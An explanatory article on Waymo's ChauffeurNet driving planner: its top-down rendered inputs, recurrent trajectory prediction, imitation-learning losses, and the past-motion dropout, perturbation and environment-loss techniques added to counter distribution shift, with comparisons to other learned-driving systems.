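# ChauffeurNet and intermediate representations in learned driving

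## What is a mid-to-mid driving policy?

ChauffeurNet is an experimental neural network that plans a path for a self-driving car. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale built it at Waymo, the self-driving car company that began as a project inside Google, and published it in December 2018. *ChauffeurNet* (2018) explains that, instead of camera images, the network receives a drawing of the street from above, which other software prepares from the car's cameras and laser scanners. It outputs a trajectory, meaning a sequence of future positions with times, and a separate controller converts that into steering, acceleration and braking. Waymo's blog post on the work, *Learning to Drive*, reports drives on a private test track, while a different planner ran on Waymo's cars in public traffic.

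In machine learning, a policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next. A mid-to-mid driving policy is a learned planner that takes a mid-level representation of the scene as input and outputs a trajectory. The name reflects that both input and output lie partway between raw sensor data and the vehicle's controls. A mid-level (or intermediate) representation is a description that people can read, made up of lanes, traffic-light states, a route, and boxes for road users. Engineers disagree about whether a learned driver should work from such a description or directly from sensor data.

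### A parked car on a narrow street

Bansal and colleagues ran a test in simulation on an undivided two-way street with a car parked on the right and a stop sign some way beyond it. They had found that a network trained only to copy drivers would get stuck behind a parked car, or hit it, when it could have edged past.

Cameras record pixels, lidar (a laser scanner) returns a cloud of points with distances, and radar adds speeds. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical arrangement, in which a localization layer combines these measurements with a stored map to find the car's own position, and a perception system turns the pixels and points into objects. For the parked car, it might output a vehicle 4.6 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, centred 22 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right, parallel to the road, with a speed of zero. The map supplies lanes and the stop sign,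 and a router supplies the intended route. Together these make up the mid-level representation. Details in the pixels that have no field in this representation are not passed on.

The planner receives that description and must choose whether to wait or move left to pass. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) built sixteen hand-written planners by pairing four ways of finding a path with four ways of timing the drive along it. The simplest path follows the middle of the lane, straight through the parked car, so the timing stage has to prevent the collision. A* search lays a half-metre grid over the road, blocks the cells that the parked car makes unsafe, and finds the best path through the rest. Hybrid A* searches over headings as well as positions, so it proposes only arcs that a car can steer.

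The timing stage compares the car's planned position at each moment with the forecast position of every other road user. One of Look's four versions does it by optimization:

minimize Σₖ Jₖ, subject to xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ)

xₖ is the state of the car at step k, uₖ the controls, f a simple model of how a car moves, and Jₖ a cost that adds up discomfort, wrong speed, distance from the path, closeness to others and leaving the road. Look uses hand-chosen cost terms, with weights set by a random search over training scenes. The code also contains judgements about traffic. For example, these planners treat a standing car as an obstacle to drive around unless it is centred in the lane and aligned with it, because then it may just be queuing.

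All sixteen return six waypoints half a second apart, while ChauffeurNet returns ten, a fifth of a second apart. The controller then works out the steering and pedal commands that will take the particular vehicle through those points. Bansal and colleagues give one reason for having the network output a trajectory instead of commands. Different vehicles may need different commands to follow the same path, so a network that issued commands would have to learn how the vehicle responds as well as where to drive.

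### Four designs

The designs in use differ in what the planning part receives and in who, or what, decides the path.

| Design | Input to the planning part | What decides the path | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure end-to-end system | Raw sensor data | A network with no explicit scene description inside it | Steering commands or a trajectory |
| Modular system with a hand-written planner | A mid-level representation | Rules and cost functions that people wrote | A trajectory |
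| Mid-to-mid policy | A mid-level representation | A network trained on such representations | A trajectory |
| End-to-end system with structured intermediate outputs | Learned embeddings from modules that also output objects, lanes or forecasts | A network trained together with those modules | Usually a trajectory |

A mid-to-mid policy can replace a hand-written planner because both take the same kind of input and return the same kind of output. Waymo did this on its test track, replacing the existing planner module with ChauffeurNet and keeping the rest of the software.

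The standard example for the last row of the table is UniAD, a 2023 research system that chains modules for tracking, mapping, motion forecasting and predicting which space other vehicles will occupy. Each module has outputs that a person can inspect, but UniAD's planner works mainly from the modules' learned embeddings, which are lists of numbers with no meaning fixed in advance by people. The planner uses a readable output only in a final correction step, which moves the planned waypoints away from space that the system expects to be occupied. The readable outputs still contain enough information to drive from, as Look showed by removing UniAD's planner and running the sixteen hand-written ones on its detected objects, forecasts and road masks.

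The designs also differ in how they are trained. A mid-to-mid system computes a mid-level representation s = P(o) from sensor data o, then a trajectory τ = π(s). Training on driving data adjusts the planner π but not the perception system P. In a system like UniAD, training adjusts both parts to improve the final plan, so a bad trajectory can change how the system processes the scene.

### Learning to drive

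Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce what expert drivers did in recorded situations. Each training example pairs a scene sᵢ with the path τᵢ that the driver then took. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the total error Σᵢ ℓ(π_θ(sᵢ), τᵢ), where ℓ measures the gap between the policy's path and the driver's. The policy learns behaviors such as passing parked cars from these examples, without a hand-written cost function for each one. ChauffeurNet learned this way from about 60 days of continuous driving, with additions to address distribution shift, in which a running policy drifts into situations unlike those in its training data.

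In reinforcement learning, a policy learns from rewards instead of recorded driving. It drives, usually in a simulator, and receives rewards, perhaps for making progress and avoiding collisions. Training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The policy can learn from its own crashes this way, but only if the simulated drivers around it react as real ones would. Waymo gives that requirement as its reason for training on recorded driving in this project.

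The idea of a neural network that drives is about thirty years older than ChauffeurNet. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a network that took a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a coarse laser range image, passed them through 29 hidden units, and chose among 45 road curvatures from sharp left to sharp right. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 computer-generated road images, each paired with the curvature that would bring the vehicle back to the road's centre seven metres ahead. The network then steered a converted van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the Carnegie Mellon campus at half a metre per second. A conventional image-processing system drove the same course twice as fast on a faster computer, but that kind of performance had taken many months of tuning, while ALVINN trained in half an hour.

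Pomerleau noticed two persistent problems. A network trained only on good driving does not learn to recover from mistakes. And at a fork, ALVINN could favour both branches at once and swing between them, because it had no input indicating which way to go. ChauffeurNet's route input addresses the second problem.

*DeepDriving* (Chen, Seff and colleagues, 2015) proposed an approach between a full scene description and a direct mapping from image to steering. They argued that a full description is wasteful because most detected objects have no bearing on the next decision. A direct mapping is trained on contradictory examples, since one driver may follow a slow car where another overtakes it. Their network turned images from a racing video game into thirteen numbers, which they called affordance indicators: the car's angle to the road, its distances to the lane markings, and the distances to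 cars ahead in its own and neighbouring lanes. A short hand-written program used these numbers to drive. It steered by C × (angle − d / w), where d is the distance from the lane's centre line, w the road width and C a coefficient that varies with conditions. Behind a slower car, it moved left if it could, otherwise right, and braked if it could do neither. The indicators were enough for the motorway driving they studied, but they don't represent pedestrians or traffic lights.

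By contrast, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at NVIDIA (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained a network with about 250,000 parameters to map the image from one front camera to a steering command. The training data was a selection from about 72 hours of human driving. Two extra cameras recorded off-centre views, which the team paired with steering commands that led back to the lane. On a typical drive near their New Jersey office, the car steered itself about 98% of the time. That figure covers only following a road, since it excludes lane changes and turns from one road onto another. The network did not control speed.

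Bojarski and colleagues' argument, which has outlasted their result, is that people choose intermediate goals such as lane detection because people can interpret them, and nothing guarantees that these goals are the best ones for driving. A network trained as a whole can learn its own intermediate goals. They acknowledged that this makes it impossible to say exactly where in the network perception ends and control begins. Two years later, Bansal and colleagues cited all three systems but chose readable input and output, mainly so they could train on fewer examples.

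### What "end-to-end" covers

In their August 2026 survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues call the term "end-to-end" overloaded. In its narrowest sense, it means a network like NVIDIA's that maps sensor inputs to control commands. Their wider definition covers any system that learns how to get from its inputs to its outputs and whose training ultimately serves an action, a trajectory or a plan for the car. They write that this "intentionally includes systems with structured intermediate representations", and they name UniAD among them. *DRIFT* (2026), a paper on motion planning, likewise treats end-to-end driving as covering several ways of organizing a model.

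Others still use "end-to-end" in the narrow sense. Kapse's *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) defines end-to-end learning as a mapping from raw sensor input directly to the vehicle's actuators, and puts mixed designs in a separate hybrid class. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists ChauffeurNet with ALVINN as an early example of models that map raw sensory input to actions, although ChauffeurNet's input is a drawing rather than raw sensor data. Guan and colleagues count DeepDriving as end-to-end, which is odd by their own definition because its network was trained to predict thirteen labelled numbers and was never trained on driving error.

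Much of the confusion comes from conflating two properties: whether a readable scene description exists between the sensors and the plan, and whether errors in the plan train the perception. NVIDIA's network has no such description, and its steering errors train the whole network. ChauffeurNet has one, but its driving errors train only the planner. UniAD has one and also trains its perception on planning errors, so it can be cited both by people who say that end-to-end driving has won and by people who say that intermediate representations are indispensable. Bansal and colleagues noted this possibility in 2018, writing that a representation like theirs "does not preclude end-to-end optimization from sensors to controls".

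### Where the scene description comes from

A planner that reads boxes and lanes can get them from very different places, and this matters when comparing scores.

On a moving car, the inputs come from a live perception system, which has a fraction of a second to work and makes mistakes. It may place a parked car half a metre off, or miss it for a few frames. Look's planners received this kind of input when they ran on UniAD's outputs.

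Mid-to-mid policies are usually trained on recorded perception output. Some datasets store what a live system produced on the road, while others use a slower system that processes the recording afterwards. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, used the second method for nuPlan, a dataset of 1,282 hours of driving in four cities. Their offline system can use later frames to correct earlier ones, so a car hidden for a second behind a van still gets an unbroken track. They also inferred traffic lights from how cars behaved, marking a direction green if cars moved through the junction and red if they slowed or stood before it. The tracks are much more accurate than live ones, which helps in evaluating a planner separately from perception, but a planner trained on them will get less accurate inputs on the road than it did in training.

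A simulator can give a planner the true state of the scene, with no perception needed. Researchers call such a planner privileged. The benchmark *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) tests privileged planners under the same rules as sensor-based systems. It takes every road user's position, heading, speed, size and category directly from the CARLA driving simulator, along with lanes, traffic light states and speed limits. Two of its five planners receive this state as a top-down image, much as ChauffeurNet does. A high score with true input is weak evidence that a planner can handle perception errors, such as a box in the wrong place.

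### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares the planner's trajectory with the one a human driver took, but the planner's trajectory does not move the car. Suppose the planner plans to stop behind the parked car and stay there. The test records an error of a few metres, then shows the planner the next scene from the human driver's actual position, perhaps already alongside the parked car, so the planner never has to continue from where it would have stopped.

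In a closed-loop test the policy drives, in simulation or on a road, and its earlier actions affect each new input. A planner that stops permanently behind a parked car fails to finish the route. In nuPlan's closed-loop score, a collision that is the planner's fault can reduce the score for the whole scenario to zero. The rest of the score depends on margins to other vehicles, progress, speed-limit compliance and comfort.

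If the other cars in a simulation only replay their recorded movements, a car behind may hit the planner's car when it brakes earlier than the human driver did. Karnchanachari and colleagues therefore also offer simulated vehicles that follow their lane and adjust their speed to whatever is in front. Pedestrians and cyclists still replay the recording because their behaviour is harder to model.

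## How does ChauffeurNet turn a drawn scene into a path?

ChauffeurNet takes as input a stack of small images that show the same patch of road from above at the same scale. A rendering program draws new images for each plan from the stored map, the router's route and the perception system's latest output. Bansal and colleagues group the images into seven inputs.

| Input | Images | What the renderer draws |
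|---|---|---|
| Roadmap | One colour image | Lanes, kerbs, crosswalks and stop signs in different colours |
| Traffic lights | Five greyscale images covering the past second | The centre line of each lane: brightest for red, mid-grey for yellow, dark for green or unknown |
| Speed limits | One greyscale image | Lane centre lines, in a shade proportional to the limit |
| Route | One image | The way the router wants the car to go |
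| The car's own box | One image | A rectangle at the car's current position |
| Other road users | Five images covering the past second | A rectangle for each vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian, turned to match its heading |
| The car's past positions | One greyscale image | A trail of dots covering up to eight seconds |

The renderer shows traffic lights by shading the lanes they control, so other software must first work out which light controls which lane. Green and unknown lights get the same dark grey, so a light that the perception system failed to read looks the same in the image as a green one. Bansal and colleagues put several shades in one image, rather than using one image per light colour, to keep the input small and to allow more light states without changing the network.

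The pictures of other road users don't include their speeds, so the network has to infer them from how far each rectangle moves across the five frames. A car doing 10 metres per second shifts by ten pixels from one frame to the next. The network can infer the self-driving car's own speed from the spacing of the dots that mark its past positions. In half of the training examples, the team erased all the dots except the current position so that the network could not just continue the car's past motion.

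The published network takes no sensor images, but an earlier design allowed them. Waymo's *Neural networks for vehicle trajectory planning*, a patent that the same three researchers filed in July 2017, lists lidar, radar and camera images among the possible input channels, alongside the map and the detected objects.

### The size of the view

Every picture is 400 by 400 pixels and each pixel covers 0.2 metres, so the view is an 80-metre square. The car always sits at column 200 and row 320, counting rows from the top, so the view extends 320 × 0.2 = 64 metres ahead, 16 metres behind and 40 metres to each side. Bansal and colleagues print the forward range as (H − v₀)φ, where H is the image height, v₀ the car's row and φ the size of a pixel, but with their values this gives 16 metres, the distance behind the car. Their text gives 64 metres, as does *Attentional Bottleneck* (Kim and Bansal,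 2020), a later Waymo paper on the same model.

The parked car from the narrow street is 22 metres ahead of the self-driving car and 2 metres to its right. It appears as a rectangle 23 pixels long and 9 wide, centred 110 rows above the self-driving car's position and 10 columns to the right. It occupies the same pixels in all five frames. If the perception system places it half a metre off, the rectangle moves by two or three pixels.

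During training, the renderer rotates the whole view by a random angle of up to 25 degrees either way, because the network could learn a bias towards driving up the image if the car always pointed that way. When the network drives, the car's heading points straight up the image.

At 100 kilometres per hour, a car covers 64 metres in 2.3 seconds. Bansal and colleagues removed motorway driving from their training data because it needs a longer view than the network had. The limited view also hampered the network at some junctions in their tests.

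Enlarging the view takes much more computation, since doubling its width and height at the same pixel size quadruples the number of pixels. Larger pixels would save computation but lose detail. In *VectorNet*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2020) measured that trade-off on a related task, predicting where other vehicles will go, using drawn images 100 metres across. Shrinking the pixels from 1 metre to 0.5 and then 0.25 cut the average error three seconds ahead from 1.32 metres to 1.21 and then 1.16. Each halving quadrupled the computation.

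### From pictures to features

The pictures first pass through FeatureNet, a convolutional network. Its first layer slides small filters across the pictures, computing a number from each patch of neighbouring pixels. Later layers slide filters across the previous layer's results, so each number depends on a larger area of the drawing, called its receptive field. Bansal and colleagues gave FeatureNet a large receptive field, which lets it relate distant things, such as a stop sign and the car's current position. They also added skip connections, which preserve fine detail by carrying the output of early layers straight to later ones.

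FeatureNet turns the view into a block of numbers, F. In the version that Kim and Bansal used, F is a grid of 50 by 50 cells, each 1.6 metres wide and holding 128 numbers. The parked car fills about three cells in length and one in width. A person can read ChauffeurNet's input and output, but not F, because F is a learned embedding.

### One position at a time

FeatureNet runs once per plan. The second part of the model, AgentRNN, then runs ten times, and each run adds one position to the path, 0.2 seconds after the one before. The finished path covers two seconds. AgentRNN is a recurrent network, meaning that it passes the results of each run on to the next:

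pₖ, Bₖ = AgentRNN(k, F, Mₖ₋₁, Bₖ₋₁)

Here k is the number of the run, pₖ the position that the run predicts, and Bₖ an image that marks where the car's body will be at that moment. Mₖ₋₁ is a memory image holding the positions chosen so far, and Bₖ₋₁ is the body image from the previous run. According to Waymo's blog post, AgentRNN also receives the picture of the car's past positions. Each run goes as follows:

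1. The network scores every pixel and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The result, Pₖ(x, y), is a heatmap of where the car should be next.
2. The program takes the most probable pixel as a rough position.
3. A small additional network outputs a correction finer than one pixel, δpₖ, together with the car's heading θₖ and speed sₖ.
4. AgentRNN also outputs Bₖ, which gives each pixel a probability that the car's body will cover it.
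5. The program adds 1 to the memory image at the chosen pixel, and the next run starts from the updated image.

Without the fine correction, every position would lie on a 0.2-metre grid. Because the positions are 0.2 seconds apart, the implied speeds could change only in steps of one metre per second.

The heatmap matters when drivers in similar situations did different things. Suppose some waited behind the parked car and others moved left to pass it. If a network output a single pair of coordinates and was trained to minimise the squared distance to where drivers went, it would output a point between the two, perhaps where no driver would go. A heatmap can have a peak at each position, and the program picks one. Later runs build on that choice because it's in the memory image.

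Bansal and colleagues show this happening with speed. When they removed the car's past motion from the input, the first heatmap stretched out along the lane because the input no longer showed the car's speed. By the fifth run the heatmap was compact, because the positions already chosen had fixed the speed. They always took the peak, but they point out that sampling from the first heatmap would produce faster and slower versions of the path. They also suggest, but did not test, enforcing hard rules by excluding some pixels in advance. Under a limit of 50 kilometres per hour, for example, the next position could lie at most 14 pixels away.

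Most recurrent networks learn what to keep in memory, but ChauffeurNet's designers specified it by hand, as an image with dots in it. In Waymo's patent, they argue that an external memory makes the network smaller and easier to train, and that learned memories tend to lose information over long sequences. ChauffeurNet runs for only ten steps, so simplicity is probably the better reason here. Bansal and colleagues also say the hand-designed memory let them run all ten steps during training and add up the errors.

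### What the network learns from drivers

Five losses measure the gap between each run's output and what the recorded driver did, and the superscript gt (for "ground truth") marks the driver's value:

- position: H(Pₖ, Pₖᵍᵗ)
- body: (1/WH) Σₓ Σᵧ H(Bₖ(x, y), Bₖᵍᵗ(x, y))
- heading: ‖θₖ − θₖᵍᵗ‖₁
- fine correction: ‖δpₖ − δpₖᵍᵗ‖₁
- speed: ‖sₖ − sₖᵍᵗ‖₁

In the fraction 1/WH, W and H are the width and height of the image in pixels. The H with brackets is the cross-entropy, which measures how badly predicted probabilities fit what happened. The image Pₖᵍᵗ has a 1 at the driver's pixel and 0 everywhere else, so the cross-entropy reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave that pixel. A probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The double bars with a subscript 1 stand for the absolute difference, summed over coordinates where there are two.

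Suppose the driver was at column 203.4 and row 306.7. The heatmap target is then pixel (203, 306), and the fine correction target is (0.4, 0.7).

The position loss does not depend on how close a wrong prediction is. The loss is the same whether the network puts nearly all its probability on the pixel next to the driver's or on the far kerb. The body loss is more graded, because a rectangle one pixel off still covers most of the right area.

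These losses only reward copying. Bansal and colleagues added the environment losses, which penalise things like collisions, because copying alone did not produce a safe driver.

Training sends errors backwards through AgentRNN and FeatureNet and adjusts both, but the errors stop at the drawn pictures. Bansal and colleagues left open the possibility of sending them further back into the perception system but did not try it. The drawing step would be an obstacle, because a hard-edged rectangle gives training almost no signal about which way to move the box. Someone would have to replace the hard-edged drawing with a softer kind.

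### Two networks that help in training

Two more networks take F as input, and Bansal and colleagues trained them together with the rest. The road mask network, a few convolutional layers, labels each pixel as road or not road. PerceptionRNN forecasts where other road users will be and, despite its name, processes no sensor data.

PerceptionRNN works step by step, like AgentRNN. At step k, it takes F and its previous forecast, Objₖ₋₁, and outputs Objₖ(x, y), the probability that a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian will occupy pixel (x, y). In training, it starts from the true current positions of these road users. A single heatmap shows them all without identifying individuals.

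Neither network's output goes into AgentRNN. They affect the path only through training, when their errors also adjust FeatureNet and push it to encode where the road ends and where others are heading. Bansal and colleagues expected this to improve the planning. Kim and Bansal later tested a modified ChauffeurNet with and without PerceptionRNN, and including it gave smaller position errors and fewer predicted overlaps with other road users. But their version also fed features computed for PerceptionRNN into AgentRNN, so shared training may not account for all of the gain.

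Because the two recurrent networks run side by side, the forecast for other drivers doesn't depend on the path AgentRNN produces. This simplification matters on a narrow street, where an oncoming driver may slow down or keep going depending on whether the car pulls out. Waymo suggested interleaving forecasting and planning more closely as a possible next step.

### From the path to the steering wheel

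The ten positions, with their headings and speeds, go to the controller. Waymo's patent gives a linear quadratic regulator as an example of how one could work. In its textbook form, this method looks for the controls that minimise

Σₖ (xₖ − rₖ)ᵀ Q (xₖ − rₖ) + uₖᵀ R uₖ

where xₖ and uₖ are again the car's state and controls, rₖ is the planned state, and Q and R are weights that trade accuracy against effort. The controller can also respect limits on speed and turning radius.

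The commands for one path can differ a lot between vehicles, which is why ChauffeurNet leaves them to the controller. At low speed, a minivan with 3.1 metres between its axles needs a front-wheel angle of about 9 degrees to follow a curve with a radius of 20 metres, while a bus with 6 metres between its axles needs about 17 degrees. Both could follow the same planned path if it suited their sizes.

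*Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (Ceresini, Pirazzoli and colleagues, 2026) does not keep this division. Its network also starts from a drawn overhead view, but it outputs 64 pairs of accelerations and curvatures covering 3.2 seconds. Curvature is one divided by the turning radius, so it still describes the path more than the position of the steering wheel. However, the training commands drove a simulated car that imitates the responses of the Lexus test vehicle, so the network learns commands suited to that particular car.

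Both designs replace each plan before the car finishes it. In an example from Waymo's patent, the car follows a four-second plan for 1.5 to 2 seconds before switching to a newer one. Early positions in a plan are more reliable than later ones, and the unused part is a reserve in case the next plan is late. Replanning can make the ride less smooth, however. Ceresini and colleagues carry out only the first command of each plan and compute a new plan 20 times a second. The average jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) was 0.07 metres per second cubed within a single plan but 1.32 in the resulting driving, because small changes in the drawing led to slightly different plans.

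### Run time, and the cost of drawing

One ChauffeurNet plan took about 160 milliseconds on an NVIDIA Tesla P100, a data-centre graphics processor. Drawing the pictures took 8 milliseconds, FeatureNet 6.5 and AgentRNN's ten runs 145. PerceptionRNN needs another 35, which the total seems to leave out, but the car can drive without its forecasts. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 2.2 metres in 160 milliseconds. The first planned position is only 200 milliseconds ahead, so there is little time to spare.

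Ceresini and colleagues, by contrast, put about 85% of their network's 15 million parameters in the part that processes the drawing, which runs once. A small network then runs ten times to refine the commands. The computation takes around 25 milliseconds on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a newer processor, although their view is 192 metres across and has almost four times as many pixels as ChauffeurNet's. They reduce the computation by using only four pictures, all showing a single moment, and encode each road user's speed as brightness. Without any history, their planner could not anticipate vehicles cutting in, which they count among its main causes of collisions.

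Another way to save computation is to skip drawing the scene. Gao and colleagues, at Waymo and Google, described lane edges and vehicle tracks as chains of short arrows. Each arrow is a list of numbers giving its start, its end, attributes such as a speed limit, and the line it belongs to. They argued that drawing loses information, forces people to choose a colour scheme, and leaves a convolutional network with a limited receptive field. Their network had 72,000 parameters, while the best image-based network they built had 246,000. Predicting one vehicle took 0.041 billion operations instead of 10.56 billion. The image network can reuse most of its work for other vehicles and theirs cannot, so in a scene with 30 vehicles the saving falls to about ninefold. On Waymo's data the two were equally accurate three seconds ahead, and on the public Argoverse dataset the average error was 3.67 metres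 with arrows and 4.49 with images. The experiment tested only the prediction of other vehicles, not planning.

Many planners now take such lists, but some still use drawn input. Of the two planners in *Bench2Drive-Plan* that use it, one receives a single colour image in which brightness represents the past, and the other receives 38 black-and-white layers.

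## Why was copying expert drivers not enough, and what was added?

Bansal and colleagues had a lot of driving to copy from, about 60 days. They put this at 30 million training examples in their abstract and about 26 million in their section on experiments. The lower number fits better if the examples are 0.2 seconds apart, like the positions in a path, because 26 million would then cover 5.2 million seconds, or 60 days, while 30 million would cover 69 days.

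A network trained only to copy expert drivers drove smoothly in situations close to the recordings, and it obeyed stop signs and traffic lights. Waymo's blog post reports that it did badly when the team pushed it off its path or placed it close to a collision. More recordings of the same kind would not have helped much, because Waymo was not going to ask its drivers to climb kerbs or nearly hit things so that a network could learn to recover.

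### How small errors grow

On a gentle bend, the recordings nearly always show the car close to the middle of the lane. Suppose the network plans a path that runs ten centimetres wide. The next drawing then shows the car ten centimetres off centre, which is a little rarer in the training data, so the next path is likely to be a little worse. After a few seconds the car may be half a metre out and pointing at the kerb, and no recording shows what a driver does from there. This mismatch between the training data and the situations the network meets when it drives is called distribution shift.

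Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage. Let ε be the probability that the policy π chooses a different action from the expert π* in situations that the expert meets. Let T be the number of steps, and J the total cost of a drive in which each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

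In a drive of T steps, the policy has T chances to make its first mistake, each with a probability of about ε. That mistake can take it somewhere unfamiliar, where it may keep making mistakes for the rest of the drive, up to T steps. Multiplying T chances by ε and by T steps gives an upper limit of T²ε expected bad steps. At five decisions a second, a ten-minute drive has 3,000 steps, so if ε is one in a million, the limit is 3,000² × 0.000001 = 9 bad steps. If mistakes had no after-effects, the expected number would be 0.003. Doubling the length of the drive quadruples the limit.

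This is a worst case, although Ross and colleagues give examples in which the cost does grow with T². They also show that it grows much more slowly if an expert could recover from the policy's mistakes within a few steps and the policy makes few errors in the situations it reaches by itself. To reduce those errors, they propose DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The policy drives, the expert supplies the right action for each situation the policy reached, and the policy trains again on all the data collected so far. With enough rounds of this, the cost grows roughly in proportion to T. They tried DAgger on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. Using it with a real car means letting a poor policy drive into trouble, which Bansal and colleagues wanted to avoid.

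Steering makes matters worse, because the formula counts each action as either right or wrong. A steering angle never exactly equals the driver's, so every action counts as a mistake. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) measured the size of the errors instead. They constructed control problems in which the effects of a disturbance die away quickly, yet any smooth, deterministic policy that learns only from expert recordings makes errors in use that grow exponentially with the length of the task. Real driving need not be as bad as these constructions. They also proved that plain copying avoids the problem if the expert's data are spread widely enough around the usual path, but ordinary recordings of careful drivers lack that spread.

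### Copying one's own past

The trail of dots marking the car's past positions causes a different fault. When a driver slows for a stop sign, the dots bunch together, and bunched dots predict further braking about as well as the sign does. A network can therefore fit the recordings by continuing the motion the trail shows, which is wrong only when braking begins. When the network itself drives, the trail records its own motion. Because the network has not begun to brake, the dots stay evenly spaced and it drives past the sign.

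Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, named this the copycat problem. In their example, a driver waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. If the recording has 100 steps, a policy that always repeats the driver's last action gets 99 of them right, but on the road it never sets off. They argue that this happens when the expert's actions change little from one moment to the next and the policy can work out the previous action from its input. Driving nearly always meets the first condition, and ChauffeurNet's dots meet the second.

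They tested the idea on six simulated robots by training another network to predict each policy's next action from its previous nine. The copied policy was easier to predict than the expert on all six, and for a hopping robot the prediction error was about eight times smaller. Some copied policies for a running robot never started to move. Giving a policy more history often improved its fit to recordings held back from training while making its behaviour worse, so a policy with this fault can score better on an open-loop test.

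*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports the same fault in simulated city driving from sensor input and calls it the "inertia problem". As *MOON* (2026) summarizes it, a policy that is given the car's speed learns that a stopped car tends to stay stopped. A mid-level representation does not prevent this, since a row of dots is as easy to extrapolate as a speedometer reading.

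### Past motion dropout

Bansal and colleagues erased the trail of the car's past positions from half of the training examples. In those examples, the drawing doesn't show whether the driver had started to brake, so the network can reduce its error only by using other cues, such as the stop sign.

Past motion dropout removes the trail of the car's past positions from only half of the training examples. The network could in principle learn to use the stop sign when the trail is missing and to copy its past motion when the trail is present, as it always is during driving. Removing the stop sign from the input drawing changed what the final network did, which is good evidence that it had not learned to do this. But even the simplest version tested already had past motion dropout, so none of the comparisons isolates its effect.

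### Perturbed trajectories

To counter distribution shift, the team created situations missing from the recorded driving. They took a recorded stretch centred on the car's current position and kept its two ends fixed. They moved the middle point by a random amount, up to half a metre along each axis, and turned the car's heading by up to 60 degrees either way. Then they fitted a smooth curve through the moved point and the two ends. The network receives a drawing with the car at the moved point and learns to predict the rest of the curve, which leads back to the driver's actual path.

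ChauffeurNet discarded perturbed paths that were too sharply curved for a car to follow, but kept those that hit other road users or left the road. Each perturbed example counts a tenth as much as a real one in training, so that the network doesn't pick up a habit of swerving.

In DAgger, the expert answers for situations that the policy actually reached. ChauffeurNet's designers instead guess in advance which errors matter, all of them close to a real drive, and use a fitted curve in place of the expert's answer. Later theory gives some support to training on disturbances chosen in advance. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) studies adding random noise to some of the expert's actions while recording how the expert responds. If the expert can recover from small disturbances, this provably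 prevents errors from growing exponentially, without consulting the expert again. On a simulated running robot, it worked about as well as methods that do consult the expert again. The proof doesn't cover ChauffeurNet's version, in which the recovery is a fitted curve rather than an expert's response to the disturbance.

Bansal and colleagues say that the mid-level input made these perturbations possible. If they move the car 0.4 metres to the left, everything else in the drawing shifts two pixels to the right, and the renderer produces the new picture in milliseconds. A camera image has no such simple correction, because a nearby parked car should move a long way across the image while the houses behind it should hardly move. The change should also reveal a strip of road that the parked car had hidden, and the recording has no pixels for that strip.

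It also helps that the network outputs a trajectory, because the fitted curve can serve directly as the training target. A network that output steering and braking commands would have to be trained on the commands that make a particular car follow that curve.

The argument has limits, because camera-based systems can also be trained on shifted views. NVIDIA's 2016 system took off-centre views from its two extra cameras and approximated other shifts and rotations by transforming the image from the nearest camera. Simulators can now redraw camera views. A redrawn box is also slightly idealised, because it keeps the perception system's estimate from the original position, and the real system might have made a different error from the new one.

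### Environment losses

Recordings of good drivers contain no collisions, so the copying losses teach a network to avoid them only indirectly. The environment losses penalise them directly. Three of the five use Bₖ(x, y), the probability that the car's body will cover pixel (x, y) at step k:

- collision: (1/WH) Σₓ Σᵧ Bₖ(x, y) · Objₖᵍᵗ(x, y)
- leaving the road: (1/WH) Σₓ Σᵧ Bₖ(x, y) · (1 − Roadᵍᵗ(x, y))
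- leaving the target path: (1/WH) Σₓ Σᵧ Bₖ(x, y) · (1 − Geomᵍᵗ(x, y))

Objᵍᵗ is 1 wherever another road user actually was at that step and 0 elsewhere. Roadᵍᵗ is 1 on the road. Geomᵍᵗ is 1 on a car-width strip along the target path. The path loss ignores timing, so it doesn't penalize a car for following the target path too slowly.

The other two losses train the auxiliary networks described earlier. One is the cross-entropy between PerceptionRNN's forecast Objₖ and Objₖᵍᵗ, and the other is the cross-entropy between the predicted road mask and Roadᵍᵗ. Both are averaged over all pixels.

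In an example picture of only 4 by 4 pixels, WH = 16. The left column is pavement, the target path runs up the second column, and another car fills the top two pixels of the third. The numbers are the values of Bₖ.

| Pavement | Target path | Road | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 (other car) | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 (other car) | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The collision loss is (0.4 + 0.3)/16 = 0.044. The road loss is (0.1 + 0.1)/16 = 0.0125, and the path loss, which counts all probability outside the second column, is 0.9/16 = 0.056. Training lowers all three by moving probability out of the first and third columns.

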